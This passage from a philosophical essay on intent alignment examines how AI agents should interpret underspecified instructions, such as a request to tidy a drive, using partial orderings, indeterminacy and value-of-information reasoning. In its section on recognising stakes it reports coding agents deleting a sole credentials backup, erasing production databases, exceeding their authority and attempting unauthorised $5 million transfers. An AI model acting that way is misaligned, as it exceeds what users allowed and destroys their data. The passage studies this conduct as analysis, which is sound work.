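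The researcher's request meets the condition. All four admissible readings rule out touching the database, and losing it is the only seriously bad outcome in the example. The readings differ on what to do with the planning document, but whatever the agent does with it, the worst result under any reading is that somebody opens an outdated plan on Friday or has to write a document again.

### A partial ordering as the target

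An agent can avoid the worst actions without being able to rank all the others. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use partial orderings, which leave some pairs of options unranked, to define what it would mean to align an AI system with a whole society. They can't assume a complete ordering, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Condorcet observed in 1785. But a society might agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices fit this partial ordering, which doesn't determine what the system should choose where people disagree.

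The same construction works for one person if admissible readings replace citizens. Each reading ranks all the options, and the target is whatever the rankings have in common. In Korinek and Balwit's example, the system can choose A. The high-stakes reply more often depends on the reverse case, in which A and B are unranked but both are better than C. If C is deleting the database, the agent can avoid it without knowing whether keeping or deleting the planning document is better.

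Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough, which would let society rank more of the options. But the readings of one person's intention can't be counted like the members of a society, because how many there are depends on how finely one divides them. If one reading treats an action as a disaster, it is therefore hard to dismiss that reading as a small minority.

Korinek and Balwit expect people to agree on many of the most important choices, such as whether it is desirable to save lives. The high-stakes reply needs something similar to be true of readings. It makes three assumptions:

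- It is possible to identify what is at stake without a full account of what the user wants.
- The admissible readings agree where the stakes are high.
- The system can tell which parts of an instruction are the high-stakes ones.

### Identifying stakes before knowing what the user wants

In the comments on Christiano's 2018 post, Rohin Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Wei Dai asked how it could determine what was "high-impact" before it had a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are. Dai thought that even "reversible" presupposed one. Nobody can undo every consequence of an action, so calling it reversible means that we can undo its effect on what we value.

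Suppose the agent deletes a folder and then restores it from a backup, but the files come back with new dates. Most teams would say it had reversed the deletion, but a team that needed the old dates as evidence in a patent dispute would not.

Dai allowed that the rule could work if there is only a little uncertainty about the utility function, because the system can then avoid any action that would be irreversible and high-impact under any plausible candidate. If there is a lot of uncertainty, almost any action could count. Dai gave the example of a negative utilitarian, who cares above all about reducing suffering and should perhaps spend everything they have on preventing space colonisation. Spending it on anything else would then be an irreversible, high-impact mistake.

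The researcher's request falls under Dai's exception. Her settled commitments rule out any reading on which ordinary tidying is a catastrophe, so the agent can work with the fairly similar readings that remain, without a finished utility function. The objection is much more serious for an AI system with a task like planning humanity's long-term future, because people's settled commitments rule out far fewer readings of such a task.

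Shah replied that he meant something more like not doing things that would seem crazy to a human, and compared this to employees' sense of which decisions need a manager's approval. Alex Turner, who was developing a way to measure an AI system's side effects, thought a sensible notion of low impact required almost no assumptions about the true utility function. His method penalises the system for changing how well it could achieve other goals, and he reported that it worked even with randomly chosen goals, though he hadn't yet published the results. Such a measure would probably flag the deletion of a customer database, but it could easily miss the deletion of the only recording of a dead parent's voice, because that loss hardly affects what anyone can do, even though it matters enormously to one person.

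In practice, people often judge outcomes one at a time. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts a harmful outcome as unintended "under a reasonable reading" of the instruction only if the user didn't explicitly request it and a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. The outcome must also violate a normal expectation about safety or context, and arise from something like a plausible misreading or an excessive use of the agent's powers. Deleting unrelated files typically qualifies, but a harmless choice about how to do the work doesn't. Applying these criteria doesn't require ranking everything the user might want, though it relies heavily on what people normally expect.

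"Seriously bad" is also vague. Losing a database of customers who left six years ago might be a borderline case. But losing the live database is clearly not one, just as the 30-month-old file was not a borderline case of "old".

### A proof that harm cannot be fully specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can completely capture what counts as harm, which seems to threaten any reply that relies on ruling out serious harm. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the classification is before one consults the specification, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

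I(O;I) < H(O).

In the proof sketch, O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. If the two quantities were equal, the specification would fully determine O, which contradicts this.

The first step doesn't follow, because a description can completely capture a fact that lies outside it. Suppose the only question is whether losing each of the four items on the researcher's drive would be harmful, and a list gives the right answer for each. The truth about harm is external to the list, but the list determines it, so the two quantities are equal. It is still very plausible that no specification covers every harm in an open-ended world, so the reply needs to hold even if the conclusion is true.

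It can, because the theorem doesn't show which harms a specification leaves out. Suppose there are four independent yes-or-no questions about harm, with each answer equally likely, so H(O) is 4 bits. A specification that settles three of them provides 3 bits. Young's "safety-capability ratio", I(O;I)/H(O), is then 0.75 whether the remaining question concerns the database or the planning document, although that difference is crucial to the high-stakes reply.

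Young also assumes that a true classification exists, so the theorem is about failing to capture it. Young's medical examples are more troubling for the reply, because a lot is at stake and people still find it hard to say which option is worse. Is it harmful to amputate a limb to save a life, or to prolong a life with chemotherapy that makes it worse? Should a hospital treat five people with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries?

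### Higher stakes and less settled preferences

The reply assumes that the readings agree where the stakes are high. This is somewhat plausible, because high-stakes matters tend to involve commitments that people have already made, as with the customer database. But the decision theorist Brian Hill gives a reason to expect the opposite.

Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, starts from the idea that the more important a decision is, the more confident one should be in the preferences one uses to make it. He represents a person by a set of complete rankings of the options. The person has a settled preference for x over y if x is above y in every ranking in the set. For a trivial choice, the set contains only the rankings that seem most plausible to the person. As the choice becomes more important, the set grows to include less plausible rankings. Adding rankings can't create new settled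 preferences and often removes some, so a preference that was settled for a trivial choice may not be settled for an important one.

Hill notes the similarity to supervaluationism, but in his model the number of rankings that have to agree rises with the stakes.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, applies the idea to beliefs, using a pair of bets. An urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone has watched 15 draws, with the ball going back each time, and nine were black. They can now bet on the next draw:

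| Bet | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Large | Win $1.5 million | Lose $1 million |

Assume that every dollar matters equally to them. If p is the probability of black, the small bet is worth 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10 dollars on average, and the large bet is worth 100,000 times as much. Both are favourable if p is above 0.4 and unfavourable if it is below. Under standard theory, the person must prefer either each bet to not betting, or neither.

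Hill thinks it is reasonable to prefer the small bet to not betting but to have no settled preference about the large one. For example, with $10 at stake the person might consider only values of p from 0.45 to 0.75. The small bet is worth at least $1.25 at all of them, so they take it. With a million dollars at stake they also consider less plausible values, which widens the range to 0.3 to 0.85. The large bet is worth −$250,000 at the bottom and $1,125,000 at the top, so their preference is unsettled. Hill supports this by comparing it to statistical testing, where the draws are enough to reject a proportion of 0.4 at the 10% significance level, but a larger decision arguably calls for a stricter test.

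In the betting example, Hill assumes that the person knows how much they value each outcome, so they are unsure only about the urn. His earlier model also covers uncertainty about values. Someone might be confident that they would sacrifice one life to save a hundred, less confident about sacrificing one to save five, and totally unsure whether to sacrifice a gifted musician for a talented economist. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* has a similar example about how the value of saving an 80-year-old's life compares with that of saving a 10-year-old's.

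If users' intentions work in this way, the determinate part of an instruction shrinks as the stakes rise, so it is smallest in the high-stakes cases that the reply depends on. Hill's account is mainly about how people should choose, and he leaves it to experiments to establish how far they actually choose this way. So it doesn't show that users' intentions are least settled where most is at stake. But it does show that this could be true of sensible people, so defenders of the reply can't simply assume that users' intentions are definite when the stakes are high.

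### Torn between two options and opposed to a third

Suppose a man about to have surgery on an infected leg authorises an AI agent to decide for him while he is under anaesthetic. The surgeon then finds that the infection has spread. She can amputate the leg now, or try to save it at considerable risk to his life. He is a keen climber with two young children, and when his doctor raised this choice last week, he was completely torn. If the agent waits, it has in effect chosen to try to save the leg.

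The reply's strict condition fails here. On one admissible reading of what he wants, amputation is seriously bad and the agent must take the risk, but on another, taking the risk is seriously bad and the agent must agree to the amputation.

The best answer is that he may still firmly reject a third option. Suppose another procedure would cost him the leg without lowering his risk of death. One of his rankings puts amputation first and the other puts trying to save the leg first, but both put this procedure last. It stays last as the set of rankings grows, unless he has to take seriously a ranking that places it higher, and it is hard to think of one. In Hill's terms, he can be much more confident in rejecting the third option than in any preference between the other two.

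But Hill's own rule wouldn't let the agent choose either of the other two. It permits an option only if it is at least as good as all the alternatives on every ranking in the set, and neither option is. Hill would have the person defer the decision where possible, as a secretary leaves important matters to the boss. A more common rule in the theory of choice permits any option that is best on at least one ranking. This rule allows both amputation and trying to save the leg, so the high-stakes reply can only rule out the third procedure in this case.

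Even when someone has no settled preference on a grave matter, some actions can definitely go against what they want. The patient's indecision wouldn't excuse an agent that chose the third procedure. But this answer doesn't make the target as well defined as the reply requires, because the remaining choice is between losing his leg and risking his life. If amputation and trying to save the leg were the only options, the answer wouldn't rule out anything. It therefore works well for the researcher's request, where the points left open are minor, but much less well when a user delegates the grave decision itself.

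### Whether agents recognise what is at stake

The reply is less reassuring if agents can't tell which parts of an instruction are high-stakes. But this wouldn't make intent alignment undefined, since a target can be definite even when an agent misses it.

Current models are fairly good at finding what different readings of a request have in common when someone sets out the possibilities for them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested models on 4,320 puzzles about tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing an apartment. The model was supposed to act if one action was acceptable however the missing preferences were filled in, propose relaxing a constraint if nothing satisfied the request, and otherwise ask a question. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, and its errors were mostly cautious. It went wrong on 14% of the puzzles where it should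 have acted, but on less than 1% of those where it should have asked or proposed a change. These puzzles were much tidier than most real requests, with only two ways to fill in a missing preference.

Agents did worse when they had to notice the danger for themselves. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that closely resembles the researcher's request. A user casually asked for a directory of five files to be cleaned up. One file was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four coding agents deleted it. Across a set of paired scenarios, one of these agents, Claude Code, overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the request didn't spell out what it was allowed to do, and in none when it did. Qu and colleagues also mention two real losses: a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and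 a Cursor agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup, in 2026.

If agents tracked the stakes closely, they should exceed their authority much less often when the result would be harmful. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared matched tasks and found only a small difference. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when this had direct harmful consequences and in 20.8% when it didn't.

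*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should carry out one version and decline or ask about the other. The best model got both versions right in 53.3% of the pairs built around high-stakes actions. Models were no more likely to hold back on tasks that changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than on tasks that only reported information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

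Sometimes the request and the command both look harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as deleting source files, and none of the standard agents reliably prevented the damage. One of them, Codex, asked the user for permission to run the command outside its sandbox. But it showed only the command, not its effects, so even a user who firmly wanted to keep those files might have said yes.

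## Choosing between readings that are equally admissible

An agent that leaves the customer database and the recordings alone still has to decide what to do with the 2024 logs. One might treat this as an ordinary choice under uncertainty, with the agent giving each admissible reading a probability and picking the action that does best on average.

Two cases in *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) make this doubtful. In the first, which comes from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, you think you promised at a party to vote for Mary, but it was a while ago and you aren't sure. You could ask the other guests, and you might hope to find out that you didn't promise. In the second, you remember every word you said, but the words were ambiguous and you were borderline too drunk to make a promise. Asking the guests would be pointless, because you already know all the facts they could give you.

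The recordings are like the first case. If the agent is 70% confident that the researcher wants them, an old email to her colleague could raise or lower that confidence, and whether she wants them is a matter of fact. No email could show which reading is right about the logs, so there is no fact for the agent to be 70% confident about.

### Delete, compress or keep

Suppose the agent can also compress the logs into a summary, which frees most of the space but loses the fine detail. On one reading of the request space comes first, and on another the record does. The options score as follows:

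| Reading | Delete | Compress | Keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space first | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Record first | 0 | 6 | 10 |

With equal weights, compressing averages 6, while deleting and keeping each average 5. If the space-first reading has weight w, deleting averages 10w and keeping averages 10(1 − w), so compressing has the highest average only if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Nothing about the researcher makes one value of w correct. Maximin avoids weights by choosing the option with the highest worst score. That option is also compressing, whose worst score is 6, compared with 0 for the other two.

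Both rules assume that the two rows share a scale. In standard decision theory, multiplying a row by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents. But multiplying the space-first row by ten makes the averages 50, 33 and 5, so averaging favours deletion. Adding 20 to the record-first row instead makes the worst scores 10, 6 and 0, so maximin favours deletion.

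The rule that allowed both amputation and trying to save the leg permits an option only if it is best on at least one reading. It doesn't compare scores across rows, so rescaling doesn't affect it. It permits deleting and keeping but forbids compressing, which is second best on both readings. This is surprising, since most people would probably suggest compressing.

### Arbitrary choice without compromise

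In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) builds a theory around this rule, which he calls Caprice. His example adapts a story by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will disrupt his body and mind just enough that there will be no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him a deal in which he pays $100 now and Omega receives thousands later.

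| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and rejecting would be worth −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, Williams sees no way to combine the payoffs if he survives with the payoffs if he doesn't, and Caprice permits either choice.

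Williams adds that Alpha should choose arbitrarily, with the chance of each option matching the share of admissible readings that favour it. Rejecting every offer, however large, would mean treating Omega as simply someone else, and accepting every offer would mean treating Omega as simply himself. Alpha could instead invest only when the prize is big enough, but Williams thinks this policy suits epistemicists and degree theorists. He presents these points as reasons to explore arbitrary choice and doesn't claim to prove it right.

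If the choice were rerun many times with two equally weighted readings, the agent would delete the logs about half the time and keep them otherwise. But Caprice forbids it to flip a coin between deleting and keeping, because the coin flip is worth 5 on each reading and so is never the best option. Williams treats choosing at random as a way of choosing, like choosing quickly, and deciding to flip a coin as a separate act with its own score. This fits the researcher's unwillingness to settle the matter of the logs by coin flip. When a random draw helps determine a language model's output, though, it is hard to say whether the model is choosing at random or deciding to flip a coin.

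Arbitrary choices made at different times can conflict. Suppose the drive is full, so keeping the logs requires buying more storage for $10. The agent buys the storage on Monday and deletes the logs on Tuesday. Each action is best on one of the readings, but together they waste $10 whichever reading is used. Williams therefore adds a scoreboard. After each action, the agent rules out the readings on which that action wasn't best, and its later actions must be best on a remaining reading. Buying the storage rules out the space-first reading, so the agent has to keep the logs.

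The scoreboard also keeps the agent consistent about what counts as old. Williams models this for colours, and we can apply the model to 99 borderline files arranged from oldest to newest, with 100 possible cut-offs. At the start, the chance that the agent will delete the 91st file is 9%. If it works down the list and deletes the first 90, which had a 10% chance of happening, ten cut-offs are left. The next file counts as old on nine of them, so the chance that the agent will delete it is now 90%. Once the agent keeps one file, it must keep all the newer ones, so it can't keep the 14-month-old planning document and delete the 13-month-old one.

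### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with this theory. Suppose the storage provider offers a credit worth 1 point if the agent waits an hour before it deletes or keeps the logs. The agent knows it will then choose arbitrarily, so on each reading waiting is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) + 1 = 6. Caprice forbids waiting, just as it forbids compressing. Yet turning down the credit seems absurd, because the agent could wait an hour, do what it would have done anyway, and be 1 point better off.

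Williams calls his boldest reply mind-making. If it is indeterminate whether to delete the logs, it is also indeterminate what rationality requires, and the agent should assume that it will act rationally later. On the space-first reading, the agent will then delete the logs, and on the record-first reading it will keep them. Waiting is worth 11 in both cases and is the best option on both readings.

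This requires the agent to treat an arbitrary choice as settling the question. When Alpha invests, he comes to believe without evidence that he is Omega. Williams finds this attractive but doesn't want his theory to depend on it. He offers a more modest version in which the scoreboard is only bookkeeping and Alpha's beliefs don't change. Each reading then gives a plan that covers every situation, and since all these plans include waiting for the credit, Alpha should wait.

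Both versions rule out compromise. In Williams's closing example, a patient is a borderline case of being alive. If doctors were unsure whether the patient was alive, it might make sense to give a cheap, mediocre treatment, which risks less money and might still help. But when it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams's theory forbids that treatment, because the expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive and giving no treatment is best if the patient is dead.

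### Readings between the extremes

The patient's case has only two readings, but the researcher probably cares about both space and the record and hasn't decided how much each matters. Williams understands conflicts of value generally in this way in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. Following Broome, he holds that there is a range of acceptable rates of exchange between the values, but no fact about the exact rate.

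In his example, someone can give a box of goods to an arts charity, where it does 20 units of artistic good, or to a homeless charity, where it relieves 25 units of suffering. The weight on art can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the rest goes to relieving suffering. At 0.4 the arts charity scores 8 and the homeless charity 15, and at 0.6 they score 12 and 10, so it is indeterminate which is better. Adding one point to the arts charity's score makes it 9 against 15, or 13 against 10, and the ranking is still indeterminate. On this model, that is why a small improvement doesn't settle a hard choice.

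If we apply the model to the logs, Caprice no longer forbids compressing them. Suppose the weight on space can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Deleting is best at 0.7 and keeping is best at 0.3, but at 0.5 they score 5 each and compressing scores 6, so Caprice permits all three. Williams's opposition to compromise therefore applies to the logs only if the researcher is torn between two extremes with nothing in between. (If compressing scored 4, Caprice would still forbid it, because deleting or keeping scores at least 5 at any weight.) The planning document is closer to the patient's case, since it either counts as old or doesn't. If moving it to cheaper storage is second best either way, the theory forbids moving it.

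Caprice also assumes that only the best option is acceptable on each reading. If the researcher would be satisfied with anything worth 6 or more, compressing is acceptable on both readings, while deleting and keeping are each acceptable on only one. Williams himself holds that we should prefer an option that is definitely permissible to one that is not definitely wrong, a principle he calls indeterminacy aversion. This principle and a "good enough" standard together favour compressing. The combination seems closer to how people judge someone who has tidied a drive for them.

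### Whether later choices must respect earlier ones

Sarah Moss, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015) that what it is rational for someone to do depends on their state of mind at the time, and not directly on what they did or thought before. On this view, an agent that bought storage on Monday isn't rationally required to keep the logs on Tuesday, because the $10 is already spent and deleting the logs is still best on one reading. If the agent deletes them, it has wasted the money, but it wasn't irrational on either day.

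Williams assumes that a finite series of acceptable choices should itself be acceptable, though he notes that some philosophers dispute this. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that people with incomplete preferences can still be rational over a series of choices.

Moss's view is appealing for people who change their own minds, but less so for an agent that spends someone else's money, because the researcher loses $10 without having changed her mind. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions could easily make this mistake, so it should keep a record of its choices, whether or not rationality requires consistency over time.

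### A coin flip with a bonus

A different puzzle arises when the outcome depends on chance. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone with a preferential gap that a small improvement to either option doesn't close, an attitude that he says may be one of "tortured ambivalence". His puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening, offers such a person two gambles on the same fair coin. In terms of the logs, they are:

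| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gamble | Keep | Delete |
| Sweetened gamble | Delete, plus $5 | Keep, plus $5 |

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) sets out two rules that conflict here. Under Stochastic Dominance, we should prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes we prefer. Both gambles give a 50% chance of keeping the logs and a 50% chance of deleting them, and the sweetened one adds $5, so the researcher should prefer it. Under Statewise Maximality, we need not prefer a gamble if we wouldn't prefer its outcome however the coin lands. On heads, she would compare keeping the logs with deleting them and getting $5, and she has no preference between the two. The same is true on tails, so under this rule she need not prefer the sweetened gamble.

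One defence of Statewise Maximality is that the chooser knows she won't prefer the sweetened outcome once she sees how the coin landed, so she may as well adopt that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this reasoning doesn't work in general. Someone choosing between $5 if the coin lands heads and $5 if it lands tails knows they will prefer one of these after the toss, but they should be indifferent beforehand.

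They also argue directly for the sweetened gamble. If the sides of the plain gamble are swapped, heads means delete and tails means keep. The sweetened gamble is this swapped gamble plus $5 either way, so it is clearly better than the swapped one. If swapping the sides makes no difference, by transitivity the sweetened gamble is also better than the plain one.

The disputed step is the indifference to swapping. To support it, Francis and Gustafsson introduce a third outcome that is clearly worse than both, such as an unreadable copy of the logs that takes up just as much room. In a gamble between keeping the logs and ending up with this copy, it shouldn't matter which outcome goes with heads, and the same is true of a gamble between deleting the logs and ending up with the copy. They show that it then doesn't matter in a gamble between keeping and deleting either, given transitivity and the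 sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any circumstances in which two gambles have the same result.

This is a good argument, and Williams's theory implies the same conclusion, because on each reading the plain gamble is worth 5 and the sweetened one slightly more. He acknowledges that he disagrees here with Miriam Schoenfield, who thinks such a bonus doesn't settle a hard choice. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, an agent that only asks which outcome the user would prefer in each case will sometimes turn down free money for her.

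### Deciding for someone else

Alpha is choosing for himself, but the agent is choosing for the researcher. If she deletes the logs herself, she takes a view about how much the record matters, but if the agent deletes them, she hasn't taken a view and may take the opposite one when she finds out. So, strictly speaking, the agent can't make up her mind by choosing for her. It can use a scoreboard to avoid wasting her money, but should stop using it as soon as she says what she wants.

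The agent also has a weaker defence than Alpha if someone objects to its choice. Williams observes that anyone who criticises Alpha for investing has to take a side on a question that has no answer, so a neutral critic can't fault Alpha. But the researcher isn't neutral about her own logs, and she is entitled to take a side because her decision would settle the question.

Influencing the researcher's decision raises a similar problem. The Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) criticises a common model for overlooking people with preferential gaps. If the agent presents deletion as the default, it may create a preference in her instead of helping her act on one she already has.

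On the original scores, an agent that picks arbitrarily between deleting and keeping is effectively random from the researcher's point of view, with an expected score of 5 on each reading. Compressing scores 6 on each, so she does better with an agent that compresses, even if we consider only the two extreme readings and ignore the fact that some compromises are easier to undo. Telling the agent to delete would score 10 or 0, depending on the reading, but she hasn't made that decision. A developer could avoid randomness by programming the agent always to delete in such cases, but would then be deciding for her and would need some authority to do so. If compressing scored only 4 on each reading, a random pick would serve her better, though she might still object if she learned how the agent had chosen.

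## Asking the user

The agent can ask the researcher instead of choosing for her. Designers often treat asking as the standard remedy for an incomplete request. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) proposes six principles for designing agents, and the second is that an agent should clarify the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome".

The effect of a question depends on the kind of gap it addresses. If the agent asks about the colleague's recordings, the researcher remembers her promise and tells it to keep them, so the question recovers an unexpressed detail. If it asks in which order to delete the old files, it interrupts her needlessly, because she is indifferent. If it asks about the 2024 logs, she has to weigh the space against a possible rerun and make a decision she hadn't made when she gave the instruction. If it asks about the 13-month-old planning document,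 she likewise has to decide for the first time what counts as "old".

The agent can't easily tell whether a reply reports something the user already intended or a new decision, since it sees a short question and a short reply in both cases. MacFarlane suggests that a definite reply from a speaker who calls some children tall may be "a new decision made on the spot in response to your question". He doesn't offer a test for telling the two apart, and the speaker may not know which it is either. The researcher might say "Keep the logs, obviously" and sincerely believe she had wanted this all along.

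### The wording of the question

If an answer reports an existing wish, the wording of the question shouldn't matter much, provided the user understands it. But psychologists who think people often construct their preferences when asked have found that the wording can matter a great deal.

In the best-known experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group had the same choice described in deaths, so the certain programme became one under which 400 people would die. Only 22% of this group chose it.

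People's stated preferences depend on the type of answer they are asked for, as well as on how the options are described. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets, each with a fairly safe bet and a long shot with a bigger prize. The students chose one bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

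Neither result proves that the participants had no preference beforehand, since someone with a settled view can still be misled by a description or be bad at putting a price on things. But in Nielsen and Rigotti's gambling experiment, participants contradicted themselves most often on the pairs of gambles that other people said they couldn't rank, which suggests that contradictory answers are connected to unresolved preferences. So the wording probably matters most where a preference is unresolved, which is also where the agent has no earlier wish to check the answer against.

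The researcher may well say yes if the agent asks, "Shall I free up 400 GB by clearing logs that nobody has opened since 2024?" and no if it asks, "Shall I delete the only copy of the 2024 raw data?" Both descriptions are accurate. The agent would do better to mention the space and the loss together, but it would still have to put one first.

### One answer leads to another question

Answers also bring new ambiguities. If the agent asks what counts as old and the researcher says "more than a year", her answer leaves open whether to count from when the file was created, last edited or last opened. If she says "last edited", it's still unclear whether a program's automatic re-save counts as an edit.

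MacFarlane points out that a speaker who has settled the comparison group and the threshold for "tall" may still not have settled how to measure height. In 1929 the Chrysler Building's claim to be the tallest in the world depended on whether spires count. Its builders had secretly constructed a spire and raised it at the last minute, and the architects of the rival Bank of Manhattan Building objected that their building had the higher usable floor. Most people who had talked about "the tallest building" before then had presumably never considered whether to include spires.

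*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* compares the problem to a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which mapmakers pursue accuracy until their map is as large as the empire. An instruction that left nothing open would be similarly useless, because writing it would take about as long as doing the job.

The regress is less worrying for a particular drive than in theory. If every file created over a year ago has also gone unedited and unopened for the past year, it doesn't matter which date the researcher meant, and the agent can leave the point open. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a similar idea from research on conversation. People aim to understand each other well enough for their current purposes, rather than completely. That aim is sensible, but the agent also needs a rule for deciding when it understands enough.

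### What a question is worth

Decision theory provides such a rule, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. The agent should ask only if the answer will improve the result by more than the question costs the user. Let U(a) be how good action a is for her, and let o be her answer. The value of a question q is

V(q) = Eₒ[maxₐ E(U(a) | o)] − maxₐ E(U(a)).

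The first term is how well the agent can expect to do if it hears the answer before acting, and the second is how well it can expect to do if it acts without asking. The agent asks if V(q) > c, where c measures the time and annoyance the question causes her, and otherwise acts right away.

Suppose handling the recordings as she wants is worth 10 points, doing the opposite is worth 0, and the agent is 70% confident she wants them kept. Without asking, it keeps them and expects 7 points. With her answer it gets 10, so the question is worth 3. Every order of deletion is worth 10 whatever she says, so asking about the order is worth nothing. The rule handles both cases correctly. It also shows that "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome" is too broad, because the agent's uncertainty about the order will alter what happens, but not in a way she cares about.

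Rules of this kind work fairly well in tests. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) tested one on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) tested a similar method on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. The method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

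A known weakness of the method is that it looks only one question ahead, so it can skip a question whose main benefit is to make the next one possible. For example, asking why the researcher wants the drive cleared might not settle anything about a particular file, but it would show the agent what else to ask.

### When there is no answer to find

The rule gives an odd result for the logs. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she will say "keep", choosing for her is worth 5 points on average and acting on her answer is worth 10. Asking about the logs is therefore worth 5 points, more than asking about the recordings. But those 5 points are not the value of learning what she wants, because she had no definite intention about the logs before she was asked.

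Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a free question never lowers the result an agent can expect, so long as it has the same actions to choose from before and after, since the agent could always ignore the answer. But they state that the proof assumes the question changes only the agent's information and not the value of each action to the user. That assumption fails here.

The result can fail if the question changes what the researcher wants. Suppose that deleting some old drafts is worth 8 to her and keeping them is worth 7. The agent asks whether she is sure, she starts to worry, and deleting them is now worth only 2 to her, so the agent keeps them. The question has left her one point worse off on her original scores (7 instead of 8) but 5 points better off on her new ones (7 instead of 2). The formula doesn't specify which scores to use.

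The logs have no original scores, so the agent can only judge the result by how she feels afterwards. By that measure, a leading question can score as well as a fair one. If the agent talks her into deleting the logs and she is content, it records 10 points, the same as if she had thought it through and kept them.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how an assistant can tell real changes in a user's preferences from tampering with its memory, has the same difficulty. If asking a question adds a loss of κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε, always asking has an expected loss of κ + ε. Asking is therefore better whenever an agent that decides alone would be wrong more often than κ + ε. But the paper itself describes its assumption about accurate answers as "close to definitional", because it defines the right answer partly by what the user confirms. The researcher could give a wrong answer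 about the recordings if she forgot her promise again, but it is hard to see how her answer about the logs could be wrong, though she might come to regret it.

The agent also can't avoid asking by searching harder. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents with several tasks that share one person's attention, where searching for a missing fact leaves that person free to help with something else. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, and at some point it is better to ask. An agent that treated what to do with the logs as a missing fact would search the researcher's old emails, find nothing and eventually ask her. It would be right to ask, but it could have done so without reading the emails first.

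### Drift-Bench++

Most tests of clarification assume that users know what they want from the start and never change their minds. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) drops the second assumption. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adapts existing tests in which agents shop on a simulated website, WebShop, or handle customer service for a retailer and an airline.

Each simulated user has a hidden intent, a list of requirements that a computer can check. One shopper wants wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20. The intent belongs to a graph of related intents, where each link adds a requirement (faux fur), drops one (the size), swaps one (grey for black) or moves to a different task.

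The user's opening message then misstates the intent in one of eleven ways, such as leaving something out, assuming something false or using an ambiguous phrase. For instance, the shopper asks for jeans that fit her budget without naming the $20 limit. Her true intent is satisfied by 14 purchases, and her message by 25. Two language models must independently identify the same distortion, and the software checks that it has the expected effect.

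Users also run out of patience. The standard user starts with 10 points of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each rejected proposal. Searching the site doesn't use any. An agent can ask at most five questions, or fewer if the user rejects any of its proposals. When too few points remain for another question, the agent has to submit its best attempt.

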